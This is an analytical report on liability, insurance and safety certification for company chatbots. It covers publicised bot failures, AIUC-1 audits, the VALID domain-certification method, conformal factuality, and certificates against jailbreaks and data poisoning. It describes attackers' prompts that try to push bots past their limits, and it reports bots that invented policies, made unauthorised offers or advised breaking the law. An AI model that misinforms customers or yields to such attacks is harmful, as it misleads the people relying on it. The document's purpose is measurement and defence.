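Failures that nobody provoked tend to cost companies more. In April 2025 the AI coding tool Cursor began logging out users who switched between devices. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" said this was company policy, but no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of cancelled subscriptions and an apology from one of Cursor's founders. The user who first complained got a refund, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025), a personal website. eWeek reports that a security update had caused the logouts and that Cursor now labels its AI support replies.

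Nobody has published the number of cancellations. Cursor's annual revenue was about $100 million at the time, so losing 1% of it would have cost $1 million a year, more than a thousand times what Air Canada had to pay Moffatt. For a company whose customers can leave easily, lost business may be a much stronger incentive than damages.

In June 2026, a salesperson at a Toronto BMW dealer withdrew a chatbot's offer to buy back a customer's car for C$27,162.79, exactly what the customer still owed on it. The salesperson said the dealer would pay C$20,000 at most. The dealer honoured the original offer after CBC News called, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. The sales manager said the bot had used the customer's debt as the dealer's price because of an employee's miscommunication.

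The dealer therefore lost about C$7,160, almost nine times the award in *Moffatt*, although it might have won in court. The customer had asked for slightly more instead of accepting, and a counteroffer normally ends the original offer. A lawyer told CBC that the customer could still reasonably have believed he had a deal, because the bot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in." This customer succeeded through publicity, but few customers can get national news coverage of a dispute over a used car.

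The dealer will now let only employees handle such transactions, according to the Miami Herald. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, recommends much the same division of work, in which a bot could book appointments with little supervision but a person would have to approve any binding offer to buy a car.

Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, withdrew its support bot in July 2026. The company had emailed a customer that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, but when the customer questioned the increase, the bot confirmed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the company also corrected the email and was reconsidering how to use AI in customer support. The bot made an in-scope error, with no evident loss to the customer.

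The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths made a smaller change. In early 2026, its assistant, Olive, talked to customers about its "mother" and quoted wrong prices, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Mitchell attributes the "mother" remarks to an attempt to make Olive more personable, which Woolworths soon reversed.

New York City kept its bot for much longer. The city launched it in October 2023 to advise small businesses, and journalists who tested it in March 2024 found that it encouraged businesses to break the law. Wilkins, a journalist at Futurism, reported that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 law forbids. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city left the bot online. The city added a warning not to treat the answers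 as legal advice, according to The Markup (2024).

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to remove the bot, though his team had not set a date. While discussing the city's budget gap, he cited the bot as an example of wasteful spending and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. Taxpayers paid for the bot, while any business that followed its advice risked a penalty. Dissatisfied businesses had no competitor to turn to, which may help explain why the city reacted so slowly, but one case can't establish that.

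### The limits of publicised cases

These cases are a biased sample. People share a swearing bot or a one-dollar car because it is funny. A passenger who gets a wrong answer and pays £60 for an overweight cabin bag may never find out that other passengers got the same answer. Off-topic answers are also easier to find than one would expect from the number of scandals. One Monday, a journalist at The Information got the website bot of Glean, an AI search company, to advise on vodka for a party and on medical and legal questions about an injured guest. The bot of another software company, AutoRabit, gave advice about taking psychedelic mushrooms.

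News reports rarely include failed attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Fullpath's chief executive said users had spent hours trying with the Chevrolet bot and had mostly failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused, but published no failure rate. A screenshot of one failure doesn't show whether a bot fails once in ten attempts or once in 10,000.

Above all, these cases have no comparison group. A company that tested its bot thoroughly before launch and avoided a scandal doesn't appear in the news, and neither does one that quietly ignored its errors. No one can observe what the same company would have done under a different liability rule. A year before the tribunal ruled against it, Air Canada told Moffatt that it would update its bot. DPD and Who Gives A Crap acted without any reported claim. Their reactions show that companies can restrict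 a bot quickly, but not how much they would spend beforehand to avoid paying damages.

### What surveys add

Surveys can include companies that never made the news. Trout and colleagues cite several surveys, but most come from organisations with a commercial interest in the answers. Trout's own company provides insurance for AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers.

Some 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI, according to *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, a January 2026 World Economic Forum article by J. Apotheker.

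*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), by Jia, Eling and Wang, provides the strongest evidence of demand for insurance. Over 90% of the business leaders they surveyed wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For the airline paying £40,000 a year for its policy, that would be at least £4,000 more. The survey was published by the Geneva Association, a research organisation funded by insurance companies. Respondents didn't have to buy anything, so actual sales would be much better evidence of demand. Trout and colleagues say demand is concentrated among technology suppliers, investor-backed companies, and financial, legal and medical firms, which leaves out most airlines and shops.

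Other evidence of demand is anecdotal. Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, quotes the founder of a marketing agency who had noticed growing interest in "AI guarantees with teeth." The founder attributed this interest to actual liability but gave no figures for how many companies had asked for or bought such guarantees.

Trout and colleagues also argue that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, are too optimistic. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells advice on this subject, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

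The contrast is weaker than it looks because the surveys covered different groups, and the businesses in Deloitte's survey were not necessarily customers of the underwriters. The surveys also asked different questions. An airline whose bot only explains baggage rules could manage the bot's risks adequately without a system for governing autonomous agents.

Companies may also rush customer service bots into use while delaying other AI projects. Mitchell cites research by Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses, in which 91% of contact centre leaders felt under pressure to deploy AI, up from 77% in 2025. None of these figures shows whether a company that expected to pay for its bot's mistakes spent more to prevent them.

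### Hospitals and medical implants

Researchers need to compare similar people or companies that face different rules to measure the effect of liability. Studies of other industries have made such comparisons, but none of those described here measures its effect on chatbot safeguards.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients in the American military's health system. Soldiers treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligent care, but family members treated there could, and anyone could sue a civilian hospital. The study also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced some patients to go elsewhere. It estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to provide extra care that did little good.

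A chatbot that passes every difficult question to an employee would be similarly wasteful. However, the government pays successful claims against military hospitals, so their doctors felt less direct financial pressure than an airline that pays its own damages.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found more benefit from liability. They studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Measures of preventable harm in hospitals gradually worsened in those states compared with others. Liability may therefore prevent some injuries, but it may also lead to some useless tests.

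A company can correct a chatbot's refund rule once and improve the answer for every later customer, so the same spending on prevention may achieve more than it would in a hospital. But hospital injuries can lead to very large claims, so the threat of damages should affect companies whose bots give medical advice more than those whose bots explain fares.

Medical implants offer a closer parallel to the AI supply chain. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant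 patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while suppliers' patenting of new materials did not fall significantly. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most such lawsuits.

The model provider is in roughly DuPont's position because it sells a general-purpose input to many companies and can't inspect every product they make with it. If injured passengers could easily recover damages from the provider whenever an airline went bankrupt, the provider might refuse to supply bots for medical or travel advice. It would probably be more reluctant to leave the market than DuPont was, because business customers account for a large share of a model provider's sales, while implants were a tiny share of DuPont's. Galasso and Luo counted patents, not injuries, so their result doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

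### Disclosure and insurance

Evidence from cybersecurity concerns disclosure more than liability. Many American states began requiring companies to notify people after losing their personal data, but in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used those differences to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. Notification costs money and attracts bad publicity, so it can encourage companies to prevent breaches. It also lets people protect themselves, just as a passenger who learned that a chatbot had misstated the baggage limit could repack before reaching the gate.

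Researchers could use a similar method for chatbots, since EU countries are adopting the new product liability directive at different times. They could compare companies' testing budgets or error rates in countries that have adopted it with those in countries that have not. They would have to focus on bots that could cause physical injury, because the directive doesn't cover a wrong answer about a refund.

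Insurers can also help companies learn from failures. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which collected insurers' records of malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to develop safety measures. Deaths and premiums fell. The project is a useful precedent, but hospitals were also adopting better monitoring equipment at the time, so it may not have caused the improvement.

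Legal risk can make it harder to learn from failures. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report after a cyberattack, because an opponent might obtain it in court. A company that fears lawsuits over its chatbot could do the same, leaving its engineers and insurer without a full account of what went wrong.

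The clearest evidence that insurance can improve safety comes from fuel tanks at petrol stations. In Michigan, a public fund once paid to clean up leaks, and owners of old, leak-prone tanks contributed no more than owners of safe ones. In the 1990s the state closed the fund to new claims, and owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimates from 14 years of records that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Owners had closed or replaced dangerous tanks to save on premiums.

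An insurer would want the same effect from a discount for a well-tested chatbot. With tanks, the effect depended on facts an insurer could check cheaply, such as a tank's age and construction, which change slowly. Estimating a chatbot's error rate takes many test questions, and the rate can change overnight when the company updates the instructions or the vendor switches models.

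## Tests and proofs that a chatbot stays on topic

The simplest way to measure how often a chatbot goes off topic is to ask it many questions and count the failures. A few hundred questions can show that failures are uncommon, but showing that they are extremely rare takes millions. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical proofs that limit a chatbot's output whatever the user types. The most relevant method for company chatbots is domain certification, which sets a very low limit on the chance of any particular off-topic reply but doesn't limit the overall chance of going off topic.

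### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an airline asks its bot 300 off-topic questions and the bot refuses them all. If the bot answers a fraction *p* of such questions, the chance that it refuses *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and for the airline's 300 questions it gives an upper limit of about 1%.

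After 300 tests without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After 3,000, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, which would mean up to 20 off-topic answers a year if the bot receives 20,000 off-topic questions a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the airline would need three million tests without a failure. If one of *n* tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

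The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble the questions the bot will receive. If a tester rephrases 100 questions in 30 ways each, the 3,000 results may provide little more information than 100 would. Questions that engineers already used to fix the bot don't count either, because those failures have been fixed. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

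People who attack a bot choose questions they think might get past its limits, so testing it on thousands of ordinary questions would reveal little about how it handles them. The customer who reportedly haggled with a British shop's bot for an hour, for example, kept trying until something worked.

Testers therefore use several kinds of questions. AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singaporean organisation, describes tests of a chatbot that explains road rules. The testers automatically generated questions from the bot's source document and checked the answers for accuracy and correct citations. They also asked about related matters that the document covered only partly or not at all, looking for invented rules, needless refusals and inconsistent answers. They then used other models to write attacks and tried these on the real bot. The rule of three applies to each group of questions separately,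 so a thousand answers about the source document without a failure don't lower the upper limit on the failure rate for attacks.

A company that runs thousands of tests will probably need another language model to grade the answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows how to certify such a grader, using a sample of answers with known correct grades. The sample may consist entirely of answers to attacks. But the guarantee holds only for the model, settings, system prompt and mix of user messages that produced the sample. The airline needs a new labelled sample if it switches models or its passengers start asking different questions.

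### What an AIUC-1 audit examines

A company can also hire outsiders to examine its chatbot against a standard such as AIUC-1, which AIUC ties to its insurance for AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements as of 15 July.

Two of these requirements cover out-of-scope output. Under C004, a company must have safeguards against output such as political discussion or healthcare advice. AIUC expects the company to detect and block out-of-scope requests, log violations, and adjust the bot's boundaries when people misuse it. Telling users what the bot can and cannot do is optional. Under C011, qualified outsiders must test for out-of-scope output at least every three months. They base the tests on the company's list of risks and record the results and any fixes.

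Similar requirements cover invented answers and unauthorised actions, such as a refund the bot had no permission to issue. The company must also have a plan for invented answers that cost customers a lot of money. These requirements would have applied to Air Canada's bot, although C004 and C011 would have had little to do with its mistake.

C004 and C011 specify neither a minimum number of test questions nor a maximum failure rate. One certified airline's bot could have failed four of 200 off-topic tests, while another's failed none of 20,000. To tell them apart, an insurer needs the test results as well as the certificate.

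Accredited auditors check the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. One auditor, the British standards organisation BSI, examines policies, processes and operational controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that a certificate lasts twelve months, provided AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. The company and its auditor agree which requirements apply, so an internal assistant with little access to data has fewer to meet than a customer service bot.

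A chatbot can change a lot in three months. The standard requires someone to approve important changes, including a new model, different guardrails or a major revision to the system prompt. AIUC also recommends that financial companies reassess the affected parts of a system after such changes. It says that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular deployment is under control.

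AIUC acknowledges that it has a financial interest in certifying many companies. Its founders argue that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, because it would lose money on certified agents that fail. AIUC also warns that reliance on a few certifiers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence." If its own tests failed to detect a weakness in a popular model, every certified company using that model could have the same problem.

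AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA launched a joint certification in October 2026, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

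### What domain certification limits

A test can only include attacks that somebody has thought of. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted a limit on off-topic responses that would also hold for attacks nobody has invented yet.

Emde and colleagues begin by defining a forbidden set, *F*, of replies that the deployer wants to prevent. To decide whether a reply belongs in *F*, they suggest asking whether anyone would want to provoke it and whether it could harm users, the deployer or others. *F* doesn't have to include everything off topic. If a medical bot repeats "The sky is blue", the reply is off topic but harmless, and nobody has much reason to provoke it. Instructions for tax fraud belong in *F*, and a love poem might too because of its computing cost.

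An *atomic certificate* covers a single reply, such as one exact set of instructions for tax fraud. It guarantees that the bot will produce that reply with a probability of at most *ε*, whatever the prompt. A *domain certificate* guarantees the same *ε* for every reply in *F*, so its *ε* is the largest among those replies' atomic certificates.

Nobody can list every reply in *F*, so Emde and colleagues calculate the domain certificate for a finite set of examples and use the result as an approximation.

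### How VALID works

The method for obtaining these certificates is VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal). It uses two models. The main model, *L*, is a general language model that generates the replies. The guide, *G*, is a much smaller model that the deployer trains from scratch only on text from the permitted subject. An airline could train its guide on fare rules, baggage policies and past replies to passengers.

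Both models work with *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. VALID handles each prompt as follows:

1. The main model receives the prompt *x* and writes a reply *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. VALID calculates *L(y|x)*, the probability that the main model would write exactly this reply to this prompt. It also calculates *G(y)*, the probability that the guide would write the same reply without seeing the prompt.
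3. VALID divides *L(y|x)* by *G(y)* and takes the logarithm to base 2. If the result is at most *k* times *N*, the user receives the reply. The deployer chooses *k*, and a lower value makes the check stricter.
4. If the result is higher, VALID discards the reply and asks the main model for another. After *T* unsuccessful attempts, it refuses to answer.

The limit in step 3 grows with the length of the reply because the main model usually gives each token a higher probability than the guide does. This gap compounds with each token, so a fixed limit would reject long replies even when they were on topic.

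Let *M(y|x)* be the probability that the whole system, including the check, answers prompt *x* with reply *y*. Emde and colleagues prove that for every possible prompt:

*M(y|x)* ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G(y)*

On any one attempt, the user can receive *y* only if the main model writes it, which happens with probability *L(y|x)*, and the check accepts it. If the check accepts *y*, then *L(y|x)* is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G(y)* by step 3. If the check rejects *y*, the user's chance of receiving it is zero. Each attempt therefore adds at most 2^(*kN*) · *G(y)* to the probability that the user receives *y*, and there are at most *T* attempts, so the total is at most *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G(y)*.

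The right-hand side doesn't contain *x*. An attacker can use the prompt to change the main model's output, but the guide doesn't receive the prompt, so the attacker can't change *G(y)*.

Suppose *k* is 2, *T* is 1, and an attacker wants a forbidden reply of ten tokens. The guide, trained only on airline text, gives each token a probability of 1/1,024, so *G(y)* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound is 2²⁰ times that, or 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in 10²⁴. The attacker's prompt might get the main model to give each token a probability of one half. The logarithm in step 3 would then be 90, above the limit of 20, so VALID would reject the reply.

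To get the reply past the check, the attacker would have to find a prompt that lowers the main model's probability for each token to about 1/256, and the model would then almost never write the reply. For an ordinary ten-token reply about baggage, the guide might give each token a probability of one quarter. The bound would then equal 1, which places no restriction on the reply, as it should for a legitimate one.

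Emde and colleagues also consider an attacker who makes the main model begin its reply with an odd string of characters to try to raise the guide's probability for what follows. This might help the attacker find a weakness, but the bound still applies to the complete reply, including the string.

The bound doesn't depend on the main model either. If a vendor replaces the model or the airline rewrites the system prompt, test results may become useless, but the certificate remains valid as long as the guide, *k* and *T* stay the same. The change could still cause more false refusals. VALID also needs the exact probabilities the main model assigned to its words, and an airline that rents a model may not be able to get them.

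### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. For Shakespeare's plays, the main model was Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and the guide had 33.7 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The forbidden examples included film reviews and an old Bible, chosen because its language resembles Shakespeare's. For computer science news, the guide had 109.3 million parameters, and the forbidden examples included articles on other subjects.

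The medical experiment most closely resembles a company chatbot. The main model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide had 184 million parameters. The researchers trained the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, then on the main model's replies to medical questions. The forbidden examples were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography.

The researchers set *k* so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of legitimate text. In each of the three experiments, 95% of the forbidden examples then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical experiment, the typical forbidden example's certificate was about 10²⁴ times lower than the unprotected model's probability of producing that example after an ordinary prompt. For 99% of the examples, the certificate was at least a million times lower.

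A domain certificate is harder to obtain because it depends on the worst example in the set. For the medical bot, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ came with 15% false refusals when VALID made one attempt. More attempts reduced false refusals, but each one adds to the bound. Ten attempts make the bound ten times looser unless the deployer also lowers *k*.

The researchers also measured how much VALID lowered scores on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. The unprotected model scored 73.4%, which fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right answer and VALID accepted the benchmark's written explanation. The test therefore measures how often VALID blocks good reference answers, but not how well the bot would write its own.

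At a 15% rate of false refusals, the airline with a million conversations a year would wrongly refuse 150,000 customers. If they all phoned an employee instead, at the $0.50 each assumed earlier, the calls would cost $75,000, compared with $20,000 for the airline's claims. An airline's guide might do better because its subject is narrower than medical research and its replies are more repetitive, but none of the three experiments involved customer service.

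### One reply or any reply

Emde and colleagues describe a deployer that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year from its set of examples. They suggest certifying that each reply in the set has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per request. Ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year, so each reply could appear up to about 0.3 times a year on average. A set of three replies would meet the deployer's target, but a set of 1,000 could produce up to about 315 forbidden replies a year.

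| Bound on each reply | Most events a year, one listed reply | Most events a year, 1,000 listed replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | About 3,150 | About 3.15 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 0.3 | About 315 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | About 0.03 | About 32 |
| 3 × 10⁻¹² | About 0.001 | About 1 |

These figures are the most events the guarantee would allow, not forecasts. Most replies in a set have much lower bounds than the worst one, and few users are skilled attackers. If a deployer added up the separate bounds for its 1,000 examples, the total would probably be much lower.

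It can't do this for replies that aren't on its list, and there are far too many to list. A piece of forbidden advice with 20 places where either of two words would work has about a million versions. If each version had a bound of 10⁻⁹, together they could appear in up to 0.1% of replies, or about 330,000 times a year in the same example. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that computing the total for the whole forbidden set is infeasible, so they certify the worst single reply instead.

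In principle, the deployer can bound the total. For all forbidden replies of the same length, it is at most 2^(*kN*) · *T* times the probability that the guide would write one of them. The deployer could estimate this probability by letting the guide write freely and counting forbidden texts. Attackers can't influence that test, so the rule of three would hold. But with ten-token replies and *k* equal to 2, the multiplier is about a million. To limit forbidden replies to one in a thousand, the deployer would need about three billion samples from the guide with no forbidden text among them. With 50-token replies the multiplier is about 10³⁰, and the deployer could not practically collect enough samples.

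A domain certificate is convincing evidence that a bot won't repeat a particular embarrassing text, such as a dangerous recipe that has already made the news, but much weaker evidence that it won't give dangerous advice in other words.

### On topic but wrong

The guide checks the reply without using the prompt. This protects it from attackers, but it also means the guide can't tell whether the user's question was off topic. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a reasonable reply to a question about tax returns but terrible advice about how often to shower. An airline's guide would likewise accept "No more than two per passenger," even if the passenger had asked about sleeping pills. The researchers suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply, so that the guide could reject off-topic answers.

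A reply can also be on topic but wrong. Air Canada's bot told Moffatt that customers could apply for the bereavement fare after travelling. The correct rule in the airline's documents uses all the same words, so a guide trained on those documents might have given the false version nearly the same probability. Emde and colleagues warn that a guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID would probably have let the bot's answer through, and its bound for such an answer is loose by design.

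VALID would probably also fail to stop a promise of £400 for a delayed flight, because an airline's documents contain many sentences about compensation. It has a better chance of stopping a recommendation for a dose of blood thinner. It might also stop the false accusation against the baggage-handling firm, if the training text rarely mentions firms losing their licences.

### Guarantees about facts

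*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to control how often a system is wrong. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto apply it to the truth of a model's answers. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and scores the model's confidence in each. It then deletes every claim below a threshold, and choosing that threshold is the difficult part.

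Suppose an airline wants at least 90% of its bot's edited answers to contain no false claims. It collects 99 typical questions, and its employees mark every false claim in the bot's answers. For each answer, the airline finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims. It then sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 90th lowest. If the next passenger's question comes from the same mix, the threshold its answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that the airline's threshold is high enough.

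This guarantee covers false claims, the kind of error that VALID lets through, but it is numerically far weaker. With a million answers a year, a 90% target allows 100,000 answers with at least one false claim. Meeting a 99.9% target would require at least 999 checked answers and would probably mean deleting much more of what the bot writes.

The 90% is an average over all questions. If nine in ten passengers ask about baggage and the rest ask about refunds, the airline can meet its target when 95% of its baggage answers but only 45% of its refund answers are free of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that accuracy for one subject or user may differ a lot from the target, and that the guarantee can fail if the mix of questions changes drastically. An attacker changes the mix deliberately, so the method does not offer protection comparable to VALID's.

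The method also treats a claim as true if the reference material supports it. If the airline checks answers against an outdated refund page, the method will keep outdated claims.

Deleting a single claim from an answer can also mislead customers. "You can apply within 90 days, but not after you have travelled" contains two claims, and a passenger who sees only the first may buy a ticket she otherwise wouldn't have bought. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning, where a step makes sense only if the answer keeps the earlier steps it depends on. That helps with mathematical arguments, but an exception to a refund rule is a different problem because the rule still makes sense without it.

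VALID's bound applies to the exact reply that passed its check, so an airline that then deletes doubtful claims can't use the same bound for the shortened reply. Many different replies could become the same short text after editing, and the airline would have to add up the bounds for all of them.

### Newer certificates

*Lumos* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to respond safely to a given request when a user adds a *jailbreak*, a piece of text meant to defeat its safeguards. In one experiment, the researchers tested two small models on ten requests, with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks for each. Averaged over the ten requests, the probability of a safe response was estimated to lie between 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2-3B and between 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B. For one request, the Llama model's range was 4% to 95%, which is too wide to be very informative. For three others, the Qwen model's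 chance of responding safely was at most 21%. With 50 trials per request, the experiment could show that a model usually failed, but not that it rarely failed.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with *data poisoning*, an attack made before a chatbot is launched, in which someone plants false or malicious text in a model's training data. It builds on a method that divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. A planted document ends up in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

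Suppose 50 such models vote on the cabin baggage limit, and 35 choose eight kilograms while 15 choose twelve. An attacker would have to change ten votes to produce a tie, so nine planted documents can't change the result. Longer answers are harder to protect because changing one word affects every word that follows. The 2026 work extends the guarantee from single tokens to phrases and to conversations with several turns.

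An airline that trains a bot on thousands of customer emails could use such a guarantee, since a stranger could add to the training data by sending an email. But the airline would have to train and run many models instead of one. The guarantee also covers only training data, so it wouldn't help if an employee typed the wrong baggage limit into the document that the bot searches.

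## Can an insurer turn a safety certificate into a premium?

A safety certificate puts an upper limit on how often a chatbot fails. To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often the chatbot will actually fail, what the failures will cost, and how expensive an unusually bad year could be. An insurer may offer cover or a discount because of a certificate, but it can't get those estimates from the certificate alone.

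### From expected claims to a premium

An airline whose bot causes ten claims of $2,000 a year has an expected loss of $20,000. An insurer that charged exactly that would have nothing left for salaries, brokers or profit. It must also hold capital for years with far more claims, and the investors who provide the capital want a return on it. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, combine these costs in one formula:

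premium = (1 + *μ*) · *E* + *r* · (*CVaR* − *E*)

Here *E* is the insurer's expected payout, and *μ* is the percentage it adds for expenses and profit. *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the average payout in the worst years, such as the worst 5%. Each dollar of capital costs the insurer *r* a year.

Suppose the insurer adds 25% for expenses and profit, pays 10% a year for capital, and expects payouts to average $220,000 in the worst 5% of years. The premium is $25,000 plus a capital charge of $20,000, or $45,000 in total. The capital charge depends on the $220,000 figure, which an insurer with only a few years of claims can hardly estimate.

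Trout and colleagues suggest a different calculation. They multiply the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the company uses its bot. They then adjust the result for the system's design, the industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once. Both calculations need a probability of failure, which a certificate might help the insurer estimate.

Premiums also depend on market conditions. In the simulated market of *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), they rise after recent claims, when companies panic about AI, and when an insurer runs short of capital. An airline with the same certificate could therefore pay quite different premiums from one year to the next.

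### A ceiling of $650,000 and an expected loss of $650

Suppose an airline's bot gives a million answers a year, and each failure leads to a $650 claim, about what Moffatt won before interest and fees. The bot has passed all 3,000 of its tests, so the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at 0.1%. That means up to 1,000 failures a year, or $650,000 in claims.

If the true failure rate is one in a million, the bot will fail about once a year and the expected loss is $650. The bound is valid but useless for setting a premium, because an insurer that charges the $650,000 it implies will have no customers. Charging $650 instead would be a guess, since the 3,000 clean tests are also consistent with a bot that fails hundreds of times a year.

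Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. At one cent each, including grading, those tests would cost $30,000, or 46 times the expected loss. A bot whose true failure rate is one in a million would pass all of them only about 5% of the time, so only a considerably safer bot is likely to earn the certificate.

An insurer can set a premium from an upper bound on claims if that premium is affordable. If the bot answered only 2,000 questions a year, the same 3,000 tests would allow up to two failures, and the insurer could charge enough to cover $1,300 in claims. A domain certificate is harder to use this way because it limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately, and the insurer needs the total probability for all of them.

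Actuaries usually handle thin evidence with *credibility weighting*. They average a customer's own record with that of similar customers, and give the customer's own record more weight as it grows. A common formula sets this weight at *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the amount of evidence about the customer and *k* is smaller when the similar customers differ more from each other.

Suppose the insurer knows that comparable bots fail 10 times in a million answers on average, and it sets *k* at 100,000 tests. The airline's 3,000 clean tests then get a weight of about 3%, and the estimated failure rate falls from 10 to 9.7 in a million.

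| Basis for the estimate | Failures a year | Claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% ceiling from 3,000 clean tests | 1,000 | $650,000 |
| Average of comparable bots | 10 | $6,500 |
| Comparable bots combined with the 3,000 tests | 9.7 | About $6,310 |
| Comparable bots combined with 100,000 clean tests | 5 | $3,250 |
| True rate of one in a million | 1 | $650 |

On these assumptions, the 3,000 tests reduce expected claims by about $190. Most of the estimate comes from the average for comparable bots, and insurers have published no claims data from which to calculate that average.

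### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate limits the number of failures but doesn't put a price on them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" for each use of a model, in which a critical failure counts as three and a minor one as a half. That six-to-one ratio may suit a software team, but an insurer may have to cover both a £60 baggage fee and an injured passenger's claim several hundred times larger. Trout and colleagues would estimate severity partly from similar mistakes by human employees. They would also use *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find out how much damage it can do.

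Deductibles and limits reduce the insurer's uncertainty about how much it will pay on a claim. With a $1,000 deductible on each claim, the insurer never pays for a $650 refund error, and a limit of $1 million caps the largest losses. These terms lower the premium, but they leave the insurer covering mostly rare, serious failures, which are the hardest to measure with a few thousand tests.

Many failures never become claims. In a study of breast screening, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. If 2% of the airline's wrong answers also led to paid claims, the $650,000 ceiling would fall to $13,000. That percentage could jump if a newspaper reported the error or a consumer association organised the victims. An annual limit protects the insurer against this, but the airline pays anything above the limit.

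The questions a bot receives, or their correct answers, can also change after the tests. In the presentation *Insuring AI*, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel (2023) distinguishes two kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, as when a strike leads thousands of passengers to ask about refunds instead of baggage. In *concept drift*, the right answers change, as when the airline lowers its baggage limit. Monitoring can detect both if someone keeps checking answers against current rules. Trout and colleagues would also like model providers to report how much each insured company uses its bot, so that premiums can reflect usage.

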